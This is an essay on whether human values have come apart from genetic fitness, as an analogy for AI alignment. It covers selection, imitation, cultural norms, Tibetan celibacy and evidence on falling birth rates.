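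The breeder chose only for colour and never thought about these fitnesses. If the breeder had reversed the standards to favour dark moths, the dark variant would have had the higher fitness. Whatever selection favours has the higher fitness by definition, so we learn almost nothing about the moths from hearing that selection favoured fitness. The equations stay the same if hungry birds replace the breeder.

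The traits that natural selection favours also change. Most peppered moths in England were light until factories blackened some cities, where dark moths became harder for birds to see. The light ones came back when the pollution fell. Some bacteria make a toxin together with its antidote, which helps them while their rivals have no defence, wastes energy once every survivor is immune, and helps again after the antidote has disappeared. Selection can even lower a population's average fitness. When a few bushes grow trunks, they shade their neighbours and spread, but once every plant has a trunk, they all shade each other and produce less fruit than the bushes did.

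Biologists disagree about whether, and how far, selection maximises fitness. According to Jonathan Birch's *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, the idea has a bad reputation in population genetics, but researchers in other parts of biology still commonly treat organisms as if they were trying to maximise their fitness. Sotala's first point therefore agrees with a common view in population genetics.

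Sotala concludes that selection favoured many desires in humans, including desires for sex, for having children and for looking after them, and that people still have these desires. The balance among them varies with circumstances, and Sotala uses this to explain differences in family size. Human motives look fairly robust if one compares modern people with the traits that selection favoured, rather than with fitness in the abstract.

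One of Sotala's commenters replied that the breeder is a misleading model of nature. A breeder could choose a colour at random, and that choice would determine each animal's fitness. In a sooty city, dark moths spread because their colour helps them survive, and selection stops favouring the colour as soon as it stops helping. Survival and reproduction are therefore closer to being the target than any particular colour.

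The same commenter argued that reinforcement learning also has shifting targets. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, might be rewarded early in training for a tactic that beats weak opponents, but no longer be rewarded for it once its opponents learn to defend against it. Sotala answered that AlphaGo is rewarded for winning throughout, whereas selection favors making a toxin at some times and not making it at others in the bacteria.

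This dispute matters less than it first appears, because the argument about AI does not need a fixed target. It needs only a drive that formed under one set of conditions and persists under another, where it has different effects. Sotala accepts that much but disputes the stronger claim that the human case shows behaviour diverging so far from its original purpose that it becomes practically unrecognisable.

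Sotala seems right that the human case is often misdescribed. The taste for sweetness generalised well to new foods, but sweetness stopped being a reliable sign of nourishment. This should not reassure developers much if, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, they can reward only the outward signs of what they want.

### Why fitness did not become a goal

Natural selection would have had trouble making people want genetic fitness for its own sake. A new motive can spread only if some people have it and do better as a result, but our ancestors couldn't have wanted inclusive fitness because nobody had thought of it until biologists developed the theory in the 1960s. The essay *Thoughts About how RLHF and Related "Prosaic" Approaches Could be Used* describes this as the lack of a "knob" on the genome that evolution could have turned up to make people value genetic fitness. (RLHF is reinforcement learning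 from human feedback, which trains models using people's comparisons of answers.) In contrast, language models already have some understanding of what their developers want, which is the essay's basis for hope about AI.

Even an idea that people did have might be hard for genes to link to a motive. Genes guide the brain's growth, but they don't specify the beliefs it later learns. They can link sugar to pleasure because the tongue's receptors develop in much the same way in every child. An idea such as "the number of my descendants" forms after birth and depends on language and experience, so there may be no consistent place in the brain where a mutation could attach a motive to it. The obstacle isn't absolute, since selection does seem to have produced something fairly close in the wish to protect one's infant, presumably by relying on cues that parents reliably encounter.

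The first commenter under the essay objected that early humans could count their children and grandchildren and compare totals with their neighbours. The number of grandchildren is a very good proxy for fitness, and people understood it, the commenter argued, yet it never became the dominant human aim. The essay's author replied that evolution probably did give people some desire for surviving grandchildren. The commenter partly agreed, but said that picturing a couple of grandchildren was only slightly nicer than picturing none, that picturing a hundred was worse, and that in daily life the wish to read books was a far stronger motive than any thought of descendants.

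If the commenter is right, having the concept isn't enough for selection to install the goal. The commenter offers several guesses about what else stood in the way. Working out how a friendship will affect the number of one's grandchildren takes time and energy, and it may require better long-term planning than early humans could manage. Evolution also usually modifies existing machinery, and genes may shape goals so indirectly that some changes of motive are practically impossible.

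The evidence here is one person's introspection. The commenter suspects that someone motivated by their number of grandchildren would have done better in ancestral conditions, but this is uncertain. A person who ate only after working out how it would benefit future grandchildren might well have starved. Hunger and curiosity may have been better guides when our ancestors could predict so little. That would explain why selection left the grandchild-counting motive weak, but it would also mean that a known and useful concept can end up motivating people less than cruder drives that work well enough at the time.

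### Whom people copy

Natural selection gave people hunger, pain and parental care. It also seems to have given them tendencies that determine whom they learn from, and these allow other people to influence what they do and eventually what they want.

One such tendency is to copy those who succeed. *Evolutionary Thinking in Microeconomic Models* cites experiments in which participants choosing repeatedly among options with uncertain payoffs prefer to imitate whoever has earned more. It also cites evidence that people conform to the majority, though individuals within a group differ a good deal in how they learn.

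Success is often hard to see, however. A novice hunter may not know who brings home the most meat over a year, but can easily see whom the others listen to. *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige in an online social learning task* defines "prestige bias" as a preference for copying people whom others respect or attend to, and treats it as a short cut to useful knowledge. Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan (2021), in *Trusting the experts*, point out that it saves the learner from assessing each person's success. This preference can also reinforce itself. In an experiment described in *Formalising prestige bias*, participants first copied successful people, then used how often someone had been copied to decide whom to copy next.

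Chimpanzees are also selective about whom they copy. In *Prestige Affects Cultural Learning in Chimpanzees* (2010), Horner, Proctor and colleagues let chimpanzees watch two others solve a foraging problem in different ways. The two methods were equally difficult and were demonstrated equally often. The observers preferred the method of the older, higher-ranking chimpanzee, who also had a record of success. Since age, rank and past success went together, the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

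It is also unclear how much of this is genetic. Many researchers think that people inherit mental machinery specialised for learning social rules, including biases towards copying prestigious people and common practices. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes (2023) proposes that the inherited part consists of general learning processes that many species share and that serve many other purposes. Children build the specialised part, which Heyes calls a "cognitive gadget", by interacting with other people. Heyes offers this as a theory to test against the older one. If it is right, more of the machinery for learning culture comes from culture itself, and less from natural selection, than most accounts assume.

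### The puzzle box

The most striking evidence that humans readily copy others involves steps that plainly do nothing. For *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) built two plastic boxes that were identical except that one was opaque and the other transparent. A demonstrator pushed a rod into a hole in the top, then opened a door at the front and used the rod to pull out a reward. The hole in the top led only to a barrier, so the first step was useless, but observers could see this only with the transparent box.

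The subjects were 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 Scottish nursery-school children aged three and four. Horner and Whiten counted the share of all rod insertions that went into the useless hole. These are the medians:

| | Opaque box | Transparent box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, transparent box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
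| Children, transparent box first | 80% | 75% |

Chimpanzees copied the useless step when they couldn't see inside the box, and almost stopped once they could. Those that started with the transparent box mostly kept ignoring the step when given the opaque one, as though they remembered what they had seen. Separate tests confirmed that the chimpanzees knew a tool must touch food to move it and that a clear barrier would block the tool. The children copied the useless step with either box.

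Children in a pilot study had told the experimenter that they thought the game was about copying. In the main experiment, the experimenter therefore told the children to do whatever they thought necessary to get the reward, a sticker, and left the room during each attempt. The children still copied, so they were not simply trying to please an adult in the room. Horner and Whiten doubt that the children failed to understand the box, because other studies show that children of this age can tell useful steps from useless ones. They think it more likely that the children paid close attention to the demonstrator's actions and took them to be deliberate. In an earlier experiment, three-year-olds left out a mistaken step when the demonstrator said "Oops" after it.

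Psychologists now call this over-imitation, and the basic result has held up well. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that later studies found it in several cultures and in adults, while chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans skip steps they can see are irrelevant. Over-imitation emerges between 18 months and three years of age and increases into adulthood, according to *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation*. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, which reviews evidence against a prominent theory of human uniqueness, still found no evidence of over-imitation in apes.

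The difference between the chimpanzees and the children is less clear than the table suggests. Chimpanzees naturally push sticks into holes, so those with the opaque box may have learned only where to poke, without copying the action. Some children may have copied the useless first step because they believed it helped. The demonstrator used the same rod for both steps, and *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* cites a study in which children copied less when the useless step involved a different tool.

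For the argument about values, it matters whether a child who copies the step has picked up a false belief that it works or something more like a convention about how one opens the box. Both probably happen. In the dual-process study, children copied kind and unkind models equally at first, but preferred the kind ones once they knew the task had more than one solution. Social motives seem to have more influence when children know they have a choice.

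Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation*, add that the experiments rarely resemble the customs they are meant to explain. Nearly all end in a reward or a visible product, whereas many rituals have neither. The scoring is also often crude. If a demonstrator taps a box three times, a child who taps once and a child who taps five times may receive the same score, even though the number of repetitions is essential in many prayers.

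A child can copy a useless step without wanting to perform it for its own sake, so puzzle-box experiments can't show that the child has acquired a new value. But children who copy this readily can take up conventions and rituals whose purpose they don't see and which they would be unlikely to invent themselves. Selection seems to have given people both drives such as hunger and an openness to aims learned from others, with much of the content of those aims depending on the people a child grows up with.

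## How did culture change what people want?

People in different societies pursue different things, although they inherit much the same drives. One boy in a Tibetan village may want to master Buddhist scripture while his brother wants a large herd of yaks. Culture can produce such differences in at least three ways. It can attach an inherited drive to something new, teach people to enjoy something they would instinctively avoid, or give them rules they follow as ends in themselves. Only the first leaves people's underlying motives as natural selection made them, which matters for the comparison with AI.

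### New objects for old drives

Babies like sweet tastes from birth, and cooks have kept finding new ways to satisfy that liking. Games seem to work similarly. Nobody is born wanting to checkmate an opponent, but a chess player can want it badly, probably because winning satisfies older wishes for status and mastery. This explanation is a plausible guess, not an experimental result.

Cultures also differ in what earns respect. *Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits* (Micheletti, Ge and colleagues, 2022) describes Amdo Tibetan villages in western China where monks study Buddhist texts, perform rituals for local households and command great respect. A young man who wants respect among hunters has reason to practise with a bow, while in these villages he can earn it through scholarship as a monk. Monks also take a vow of celibacy, which breaks the usual link between high status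 and having many children.

Culture can extend an aversion too. Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues (2019), in *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation*, note that many societies have built on an innate aversion to incest by forbidding marriage to certain cousins. The medieval Western Church, later the Roman Catholic Church, went much further. Early in the second millennium it forbade marriage between sixth cousins, who share about one gene in 8,000 through their common ancestors. It also forbade marriage to in-laws, step-relatives and spiritual kin such as godparents, with whom people may share no recent ancestors. It is uncertain how far people came to feel an aversion to these marriages, since they could obey the bans without finding the marriages repugnant.

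In all these cases, as with sweeteners, the drive itself may be just what it was in the Pleistocene.

### Learning to like the burn

People who like chillies have come to enjoy a sensation they once disliked. Capsaicin, the compound that makes chillies hot, activates nerve endings that also respond to painful heat. Young children and most other mammals reject it, yet much of humanity eats it by choice.

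The psychologist Paul Rozin and Deborah Schiller studied how this happens in *The Nature and Acquisition of a Preference for Chili Pepper by Humans* (1980), which compared people in a village in highland Mexico with Americans. Parents in the village did not reward their children for eating chilli. Small children ate mild food, saw that everyone older ate it hot, and received a little more chilli as they grew. Within a few years they were adding it themselves.

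Rozin and Schiller found that chilli eaters had lost little or no sensitivity to the burn, and people who liked chilli said that they liked the burn itself. Repeated exposure doesn't seem to be enough to create this liking. The village's dogs and pigs ate scraps seasoned with chilli but did not come to prefer them, and Rozin had very little success when he tried to give laboratory rats a taste for it. The few animals that did acquire one were mostly pets or captive chimpanzees that lived closely with people, which suggests that social contact plays a part.

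Rozin later called this kind of pleasure "benign masochism". The body reacts as if it were in danger while the person knows that it isn't, and people enjoy the contrast, as they do on a roller coaster. This explanation may be right, but the evidence from the village doesn't distinguish it from others, such as a child's wish to eat like an adult. The evidence is also observational, since no one randomly assigned children to families that ate chilli.

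The exception that culture has made to the avoidance of pain is also quite narrow. Someone who loves chilli still snatches a hand away from a hot pan and hates getting chilli in the eye. Chillies are rich in vitamins, so the exception may do no harm to fitness. Even so, people go from avoiding the burn of chilli to seeking it within a single childhood, without any change in their genes.

### Rules that become ends

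Many rules require people to do things they neither like nor learn to like. Gintis notes in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism* (2003) that people who have internalised such a rule enforce it partly on themselves, through shame, guilt and loss of self-esteem. For example, they will tell the truth even when they would gain by lying.

It is puzzling that natural selection would favour a capacity to take on new values, since someone who told the truth only when it benefited them would seem to do better than someone who valued honesty. Gintis, an economist, replies that people follow their drives instead of calculating fitness, and that those drives became a poor guide to fitness once culture was changing faster than genes. A child who came to value cleanliness or planning ahead could immediately make up for some of the drives' shortcomings. On this account, the capacity to take on new values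 evolved in response to distribution shift, because the old values no longer worked as well.

Gintis's model has one gene with two variants. The first lets its bearers internalise norms, at a small fitness cost u. The second does not. A useful norm multiplies its holder's fitness by 1 + t, so someone who has both the capacity and the norm has fitness

(1 − u)(1 + t),

compared with 1 for someone who has neither. Gintis assumes that this product is greater than 1, and in simulations the capacity and the norm then persisted once everyone had them.

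Getting started is harder. A rare carrier nearly always has children with a non-carrier. Each child has one chance in two of inheriting the gene, and a child who inherits it has one chance in two of taking up the norm. If couples have two children on average, a carrier with the norm therefore leaves only half a successor who has both. To spread from rarity, the combination needs

(1 − u)(1 + t) > 2,

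so the norm must more than double its holder's fitness. In Gintis's own simulations u is 0.05 and t is 0.3, which gives a product of only 1.235. The capacity can still spread if people who follow norms tend to marry each other, if parents pass the norm on more often than chance would predict, or if the capacity is useful for some other reason.

Suppose next that there is also an altruistic norm, which helps the group but reduces its holder's fitness by a fraction s. The same gene makes people receptive to both norms. Children also learn norms outside the family, through gossip, ritual and the threat of ostracism. Where nearly everyone is an altruist, let γ be the share of children who did not learn altruism at home but pick it up from others. People without the norm have more children, by a factor of 1/(1 − s), but society converts a share γ of those children. Each generation, the number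 of non-altruists is multiplied by

(1 − γ) / (1 − s),

which is less than 1 whenever s is smaller than γ. If altruism costs 5 per cent of fitness and society converts 30 per cent of the children who lack it, the factor is about 0.74. The non-altruists then dwindle by a quarter each generation although they have larger families. Altruism "hitchhikes" on the usefulness of most other norms, and this is how a capacity to absorb norms can spread even though some norms cost their holders offspring.

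A mutation that let people absorb the useful norms and ignore the costly ones would seem to undo this. Gintis doubts that such a mutation could arise, because norms have no marker that would let a gene distinguish the two kinds, and societies keep producing new norms. Even adults struggle to tell them apart, and many people have believed that immorality causes disease, just as poor hygiene does. But people sometimes drop a norm when they see others prosper without it, and in the model altruism collapses if this tendency is strong enough. The model also allows for norms that harm everyone, and which norms last depends partly on competition between groups with different norms.

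In *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization* (2017), Sergey Gavrilets and Peter Richerson simulated people who decide whether to join a group effort and whether to punish those who don't. These people care only about material payoffs at first, but a capacity to value a social norm for its own sake can evolve, and they then weigh the norm against the payoff. This internalisation evolved readily in both types of task they simulated, which NIMBioS, an American institute for mathematical biology, describes as "us-vs.-nature", such as defence against predators, and "us-vs.-them", such as fighting over territory.

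In Gavrilets and Richerson's simulations, the internalization of norms evolved much more easily when groups promoted punishing free riders than when they promoted only participation. This may be because, as Gintis's paper suggests, cooperating is a constant burden, whereas punishers need to act only when someone shirks, and they can share the work. If 85 per cent of a group will punish and 5 per cent shirk, the burden on each punisher is about 6 per cent of the burden of cooperating. Most people in the simulations ended up moderately attached to norms, but a few would sacrifice almost anything for the group and a few were unaffected by norms.

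These models show how norm internalisation could have evolved, but not that it did evolve that way. *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize* (2021) criticises them for assuming part of the answer, either an outside benefit to conforming or an outside pressure to internalise. In its own model, internalisers remain a minority but make others more cooperative. Internalisation may also have evolved because people choose partners who want to do the right thing. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* argues that when survival depends on sharing food, it makes sense to prefer a companion who finds sharing rewarding over one who shares only when watched. Wanting to share would then help people attract companions.

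### Fairness in 15 societies

If people internalise the norms they grow up with, they should treat strangers differently depending on the institutions around them, even when they face no punishment. Joseph Henrich and colleagues tested this in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010). Their 2,148 participants came from 15 societies, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, Fijian villagers and wage earners in Missouri, and played three anonymous games for about a day's local wages.

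In the dictator game, one player divides the money and the other has to accept it. In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse the offer, in which case neither gets anything. In the third-party punishment game, an onlooker can give up money to reduce a stingy player's income. The dictator game is the most informative about values, because a selfish player has no reason to give anything away.

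Average offers in the dictator game ranged from about a quarter of the money to nearly half. People offered more in societies where households bought more of their food in markets instead of growing, hunting or gathering it. They also offered more if they belonged to a world religion (Christianity or Islam in this sample). A society with only market food and a world religion was associated with offers roughly 23 percentage points higher than one with no market food and a local religion. Larger communities were also more willing to punish low offers. Henrich and colleagues conclude that markets and world religions spread norms for treating strangers fairly, and that these norms made large societies possible.

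This fits the idea that people absorb norms, but the study didn't assign anyone to a market or a religion. People who already dealt fairly with strangers may have found it easier to trade, and missions may have brought schools and roads as well as religion. It is also unclear what a low offer means. A forager who shares meat every day may have no rule about a windfall from a visiting scientist and keep it without feeling unfair. If so, the games show which situations a norm covers more than how much people care about fairness in general.

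### Church rules and the psychology of strangers

The medieval marriage bans may have had much wider effects than anyone intended. Schulz, Henrich and colleagues note that most farming societies organised life around clans and extended families. People who depended on relatives for land, protection and a spouse benefited from being loyal and obedient. The Western Church undermined these networks by banning cousin marriage and polygamy, and by encouraging couples to choose each other and set up their own households. By 1500 much of Europe lived in small, fairly independent families. Schulz and colleagues argue that children who grew up in these families became more individualistic, less conformist and fairer to strangers.

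To test this, the team calculated how long each country's population had lived under the Western Church before 1500, allowing for later migration, and compared it with 24 psychological measures. The correlation between centuries under the Church and a combined scale of 17 of these measures was 0.63. After adjustment for geography, another 500 years of exposure was associated with a difference of 0.8 to 1.15 standard deviations in creativity, respect for tradition, attachment to the existing social order and trust in outsiders. Time under the Eastern Church, which never adopted such broad bans on cousin marriage, showed no comparable relationship after the same adjustment.

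One of the measures comes close to a real-world test of whether people have internalised norms. Diplomats at the United Nations in New York were immune from parking fines, so they had little reason to pay except their own scruples. According to *Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* (2019), diplomats from countries with more cousin marriage were more likely to get tickets and less likely to pay them.

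Countries differ in so many ways that a correlation between them is weak evidence of a cause. The team therefore also compared regions within European countries, and adult children of immigrants living in the same country. In both comparisons, people whose ancestors had spent longer under the Western Church tended to be more individualistic and more trusting. The comparison of immigrants' children matters most, because they live under the same laws and in the same economy but their parents come from different backgrounds. But parents pass on genes and money as well as customs, so even this comparison cannot isolate culture.

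Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that history offers no decisive natural experiment. The Church's rules may have taken hold most easily where family ties were already loosening, and it is unclear how much of the Church's influence came from changing kinship and how much from its other teachings. Trust is also partly a belief about how others behave, so someone who distrusts strangers may value honesty as much as anyone else but live where strangers often cheat. Asking people whether they would lie in court to protect a friend whose reckless driving had killed a pedestrian measures values better, but the team had answers from only 43 countries.

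### The monks of Gansu

Lifelong celibacy looks like the clearest case of a norm that ruins the fitness of those who follow it. Micheletti and colleagues studied it in Gansu province, where many Tibetan families used to send a son to the local monastery, usually between the ages of seven and ten. The eldest son generally inherited the household, so the monk was nearly always a younger one. Parents in Tibetan communities give reasons including religious merit, a promise made when the boy was ill, poverty and the wish to keep the family's herd undivided.

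The survey covered 530 households with 268 living monks. Men with a monk brother had 1.75 times as many children as men whose brothers were all laymen, and about as many as men with no brothers. Men with a monk son had 1.15 times as many grandchildren as other men. The obvious explanation is inheritance, because a monk takes no share of the family's wealth, so his brothers have one fewer rival for it.

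A celibate monk can still spread his genes by helping his brothers have children. Let c be his reproductive loss and b his brothers' gain. In Micheletti and colleagues' model, his parents benefit whenever b > c, because they are equally related to all their sons. The monk is more closely related to himself than to his brothers, so he needs a larger gain to benefit. In the simplest case, in which all the young men move away before they compete for wives, a monk with full brothers benefits only if b/2 > c. If b is between c and 2c, celibacy serves his parents' genetic interests but harms his own. If he only stays out of the competition, without helping his brothers in particular, celibacy never brings a net genetic benefit, because other men in the group share the opportunity he gives up.

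Von Pein, Harper and Zietsch (2023), in *No evidence that religious celibacy confers inclusive fitness benefits*, objected that a benefit to the brothers is not enough. A monk and his brother have 1.75 times the average number of children between them, which is fewer than the two times the average that two lay sons with average families have. Von Pein and colleagues also pointed out that the comparison of grandfathers included men with only one son, and such men would hardly ever send that son to a monastery.

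In their reply, *Studying human culture with small datasets and evolutionary models* (2023), Micheletti, Ge and colleagues reran both comparisons. Among firstborn men with just one younger brother, those whose brother was a monk had 1.59 times as many children. Among men with at least two sons, fathers of monks had about 14 per cent more grandchildren, but with only 236 men in the sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 14 per cent fewer to 51 per cent more.

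Micheletti and colleagues also argue that the brother need not have twice as many children for the family to break even. In their sample, firstborn men with a brother had 1.08 children on average and younger brothers had 0.45, so a family that gives up a younger son breaks even if the elder has about 1.4 times as many children as he otherwise would. By that measure, 1.59 times as many would be enough. But the sample included men still in their teens or twenties, and some of the younger brothers had had less time to become fathers. Once they have caught up, the break-even point will be closer to two.

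The benefit to brothers therefore looks real, but a net gain for the family remains unproven. The data rule out a large loss of grandchildren, which is surprising for a custom that takes a healthy son out of the marriage market. *Having a monk in the family and all-cause mortality* reports that older people in these communities were less likely to die over seven years if their household had a monk, though few of them would have gone on to have more children.

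A wider survey gives the inheritance explanation some support. Šaffa, Sherbaji and Mace (2026), in *Religious celibacy is linked to marriage and wealth transmission practices*, compared 352 societies, 51 of which had some form of lifelong religious celibacy. Celibacy was clearly rarer in polygynous societies and probably more common where people inherit land. Among the societies with celibates, monks were more likely where the groom's family pays for a marriage. Nuns were more likely where the bride's family pays, though this result is less certain. We would expect this pattern if parents use monasteries to reduce the number of children who need an expensive start in life. But Šaffa and colleagues had no direct measure of competition between siblings, and they counted a society as having no celibates if ethnographers hadn't mentioned any.

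A monk may sincerely want enlightenment and regard his family's herds as a distraction. If his celibacy does help his relatives have children, that is because his parents chose it for him and the monastery's rules keep him from claiming an inheritance, not because he wants nephews. Someone can therefore hold values that have very little to do with reproductive fitness while living in a way that still serves it reasonably well.

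### One channel for skills and values

In the simplest version of the argument about AI, capabilities grow while values stay where training left them. Humans, by contrast, acquired skills and values together, from the same teachers. A Mexican child learns to cook with chilli and to like it at the same table. A novice learns to read from the monks who teach him that celibacy is admirable. If Gintis is right, this happens because a learner who could absorb only useful lessons would need to know in advance which ones were useful.

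Some inherited motives persisted. People in every society still get hungry, avoid most kinds of pain and care about their children, and much cultural change has worked by giving these motives new objects. But the chilli eater, the scrupulous diplomat and the monk all want things that their genes did not specify and that they probably would not have wanted if they had grown up somewhere else. Yudkowsky's earlier account, which mentions cultural evolution, allows for this, but the sweetener example in Yudkowsky and Soares's book does not.

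If the human case is any guide to AI, it suggests a system whose values keep changing as it learns. That could be better or worse for developers than a system with fixed, slightly wrong values, depending largely on whom it learns from. The same was true of the boys sent to the monastery, whose parents chose their teachers with the family's interests in mind.

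## Do falling birth rates show that human values came apart from genetic fitness?

Few people become monks, but people in most of the world now have small families. The spread of small families is the main evidence for the third premise, that human values stopped promoting genetic fitness once culture changed the conditions people lived in.

As a society develops, fewer people die young, and after a while the birth rate falls too. Demographers call this the demographic transition. The usual measure of births is the total fertility rate, the average number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current rates. Without migration, a population needs a rate of about 2.1 to keep its size, or slightly more where many children die young.

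The world's total fertility rate fell from 3.31 in 1990 to 2.25, according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*. INED's *All countries*, a table by the French demographic institute based on the same data, gives rates of 3.89 for Africa, 1.87 for Asia and 1.41 for Europe. MUFG's *Startling Math of TFR* (2026) lists UN estimates for 2026 for the world's 20 largest economies. Only Saudi Arabia, at 2.27, is above the replacement level of 2.1, and the lowest rate is 0.76. *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States* (Chamie, 2026) reports that the US rate has reached a record low of 1.6.

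In August 2026, Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimated that world fertility had probably fallen below replacement. As far as they know, this had never happened before, even in wars or pandemics, according to Kurs' *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*. They put the world fertility rate at about 2.2 or lower, as the Chinese outlet 红星新闻 reports in *新研究* (2026). That is so close to replacement that the exact year fertility fell below it is uncertain.

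### When a small family serves fitness

A low birth rate doesn't by itself show that people have stopped serving their genetic interests. For most of prehistory human numbers grew very slowly, so the average woman must have had barely more than two children who survived to have their own, however many she wanted. Selection also works on differences between people, so if everyone had half as many children, no version of a gene would become rarer relative to the others.

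The useful comparison is between the number of descendants people leave and the number they would have left with a larger family. Suppose that children from a family of n go on to have 3 − 0.4n children each. Their parents then have

n × (3 − 0.4n)

grandchildren. Three children produce 5.4 grandchildren, four produce 5.6 and five produce only 5, so a couple who stopped at four would be doing the best they could for their genes. If family size had no effect on how many children the next generation had, a fifth child would bring as many extra grandchildren as the first.

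Such trade-offs occur. In *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008) used church registers to follow three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and reported evidence that having more children somewhat reduced those children's own survival or reproduction. The question is whether the same trade-off can explain the small families of rich modern countries.

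### Three explanations

One theory holds that parents who have two children and educate them well will have fewer descendants at first but more later, because wealth passes down the family and eventually allows it to grow.

A second theory is that drives that evolved in past environments no longer promote reproduction as they once did. In the simplest version, people wanted sex, contraception separated sex from reproduction, and selection hasn't had time to respond. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, a review of the evolutionary theories, calls this adaptive lag. *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) describes the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan's version, which gives more weight to status. He argues that people evolved to seek wealth and status, and to limit their families when children got in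 the way, because wealth and status used to be good predictors of how many children would survive and reproduce. In a modern economy, parents can spend almost without limit on a child's education. Nearly all children now survive anyway, so the spending raises status but doesn't increase the number of descendants.

The third theory is that people copy small families from one another, as they copy other customs. A couple may have two children because their friends or the people they admire do, whether or not two is the best number for them.

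These theories can be combined, since a few ambitious families might start having fewer children for status and others might then copy them. But contraception alone is a poor explanation, because better contraceptives make it easier to have a small family only if people already want one. Fertility in Poland also began to fall around 1910, half a century before the pill.

### Four generations in Uppsala

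Goodman and colleagues tested the first theory with records of 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. They also had data on these people's parents and all their registered descendants up to the end of 2009.

Growing up in a small family helped children get ahead. People from families with one or two children had school marks 0.33 standard deviations higher, and adult family incomes 0.21 standard deviations higher, than people from families with seven or more. The difference in university entry was larger, at 0.96 on a comparable scale. The benefit was greatest in families that already had high status, perhaps because the state paid for everyone's basic schooling and only richer parents could add private tuition. Some of the advantage lasted into the great-grandchildren's generation.

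It did not produce more descendants. Children in large families were somewhat more likely to die young, but in later generations Goodman and colleagues found no sign that a large family had reduced its descendants' survival, marriage or fertility. They also estimated each person's long-term fitness as

W = Σ rᵢvᵢ,

where the sum covers all the person's descendants, rᵢ is the share of genes that descendant i inherited from the person, and vᵢ is the number of further children that descendant could expect to have. A great-grandchild has r = 1/8, so a newborn great-granddaughter who can expect two children adds 0.25. Someone whose descendants are all past having children scores nothing, however many of them there are.

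Estimated fitness rose in a straight line with the number of children a person had, even for the largest families, with a correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because people without children necessarily score zero, but that cannot explain why the line stayed straight among parents with many children. People in the study had 1.7 children on average, far fewer than would have maximised their number of descendants.

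The educational advantage faded with each generation. The size of the original family explained 2 per cent of the variation in education among the children, 1.1 per cent among the grandchildren and 0.3 per cent among the great-grandchildren. A defender of the first theory could say that the benefits take longer than four generations to arrive, but an advantage that weak has little chance of making up for the missing births.

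The study covers part of one country, whose unusually generous welfare state may have protected children in large families. It also leaves out anything people did for their siblings' descendants, which is part of inclusive fitness and was important for the monks of Gansu. Still, it is the best available evidence that people's behaviour no longer serves their fitness nearly as well as it could, though it doesn't show that their motives changed. Parents who limited their families and pushed their children through school behaved just as Kaplan would expect of people with an old wish for status.

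### Neighbours in rural Poland

If parents considered only how another child would affect their own family, their neighbours' schooling should make little difference to how many children they had. Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline*. They studied 21 villages and one town in a farming area of Poland, which were close together, shared a religion and had similar economies. Families were large by Polish standards, and women over 45 had an average of 3.8 children.

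The team interviewed 1,995 women. Within a community, a woman whose education was one standard deviation higher had about 13 per cent fewer children. Women had a further 18 per cent fewer children where the community's average education was one standard deviation higher, whatever their own education. The model predicted 3.25 children for a woman in the least educated community and 1.64 for a comparable woman in the most educated one. These estimates allow for differences in wealth, farming, population density and involvement in the market economy.

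The difference in family size between communities came from women with little schooling, who had fewer children where more of their neighbours had been to university. Highly educated women did not have even fewer children when they lived among others like themselves, which is evidence against the idea that educated parents were competing ever harder over their children's prospects. Family sizes also varied less within the better educated communities, even though levels of education varied no less there.

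A preference for small families most likely spread through friendship. For each standard deviation increase in a community's education, women's friends and other close contacts were about 12 per cent better educated, though these networks were no larger and contained no fewer relatives. Nearly half of the contacts lived outside the woman's own community, so the preference could easily have passed from one village to the next.

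However, Colleran and colleagues interviewed women at only one time, so they did not observe anyone changing her mind. Women who wanted small families may have moved to places where small families were normal. The researchers also did not measure norms directly. A woman might copy her neighbours because she had come to believe that two children was the right number, or because she could see that families with two children did better.

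### Soap operas in Brazil

Brazil provides a better test of cause and effect, because television, a new source of examples, reached different places at different times. The country's fertility rate fell from 6.3 in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000. The government had no policy of limiting births, and advertising contraceptives was illegal for a time. The share of households with a television rose from 8 per cent in 1970 to 81 per cent in 1991, and much of the country watched the evening soap opera on Rede Globo, the network that made nearly all of Brazil's soap operas.

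*Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008) examined 115 Globo soap operas shown between 1965 and 1999. Of the main female characters aged 50 or under, 72 per cent had no children and 21 per cent had one. Writers who opposed the military government wrote many of the scripts, and used them to criticise traditional values and show women pursuing careers and love.

The researchers compared births in each part of Brazil before and after Globo's signal arrived, using other areas as a control. In the version published in 2012, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012), the signal lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points, or 5 per cent of the average. An extra 1.6 years of schooling had a similar effect. Globo's arrival accounted for about 7 per cent of the country's fall in fertility.

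La Ferrara and colleagues found no decline in births in the years before the television signal arrived, and the government gave out broadcasting licences largely as political favours. Both facts make it less likely that television simply reached places where births were already falling. In their 2008 estimates, the signal made no clear difference to births among women under 25, but reduced them by 8 per cent among those aged 25 to 34 and by 11 per cent among those aged 35 to 44. Women seem to have started having children at the same age as before but stopped earlier.

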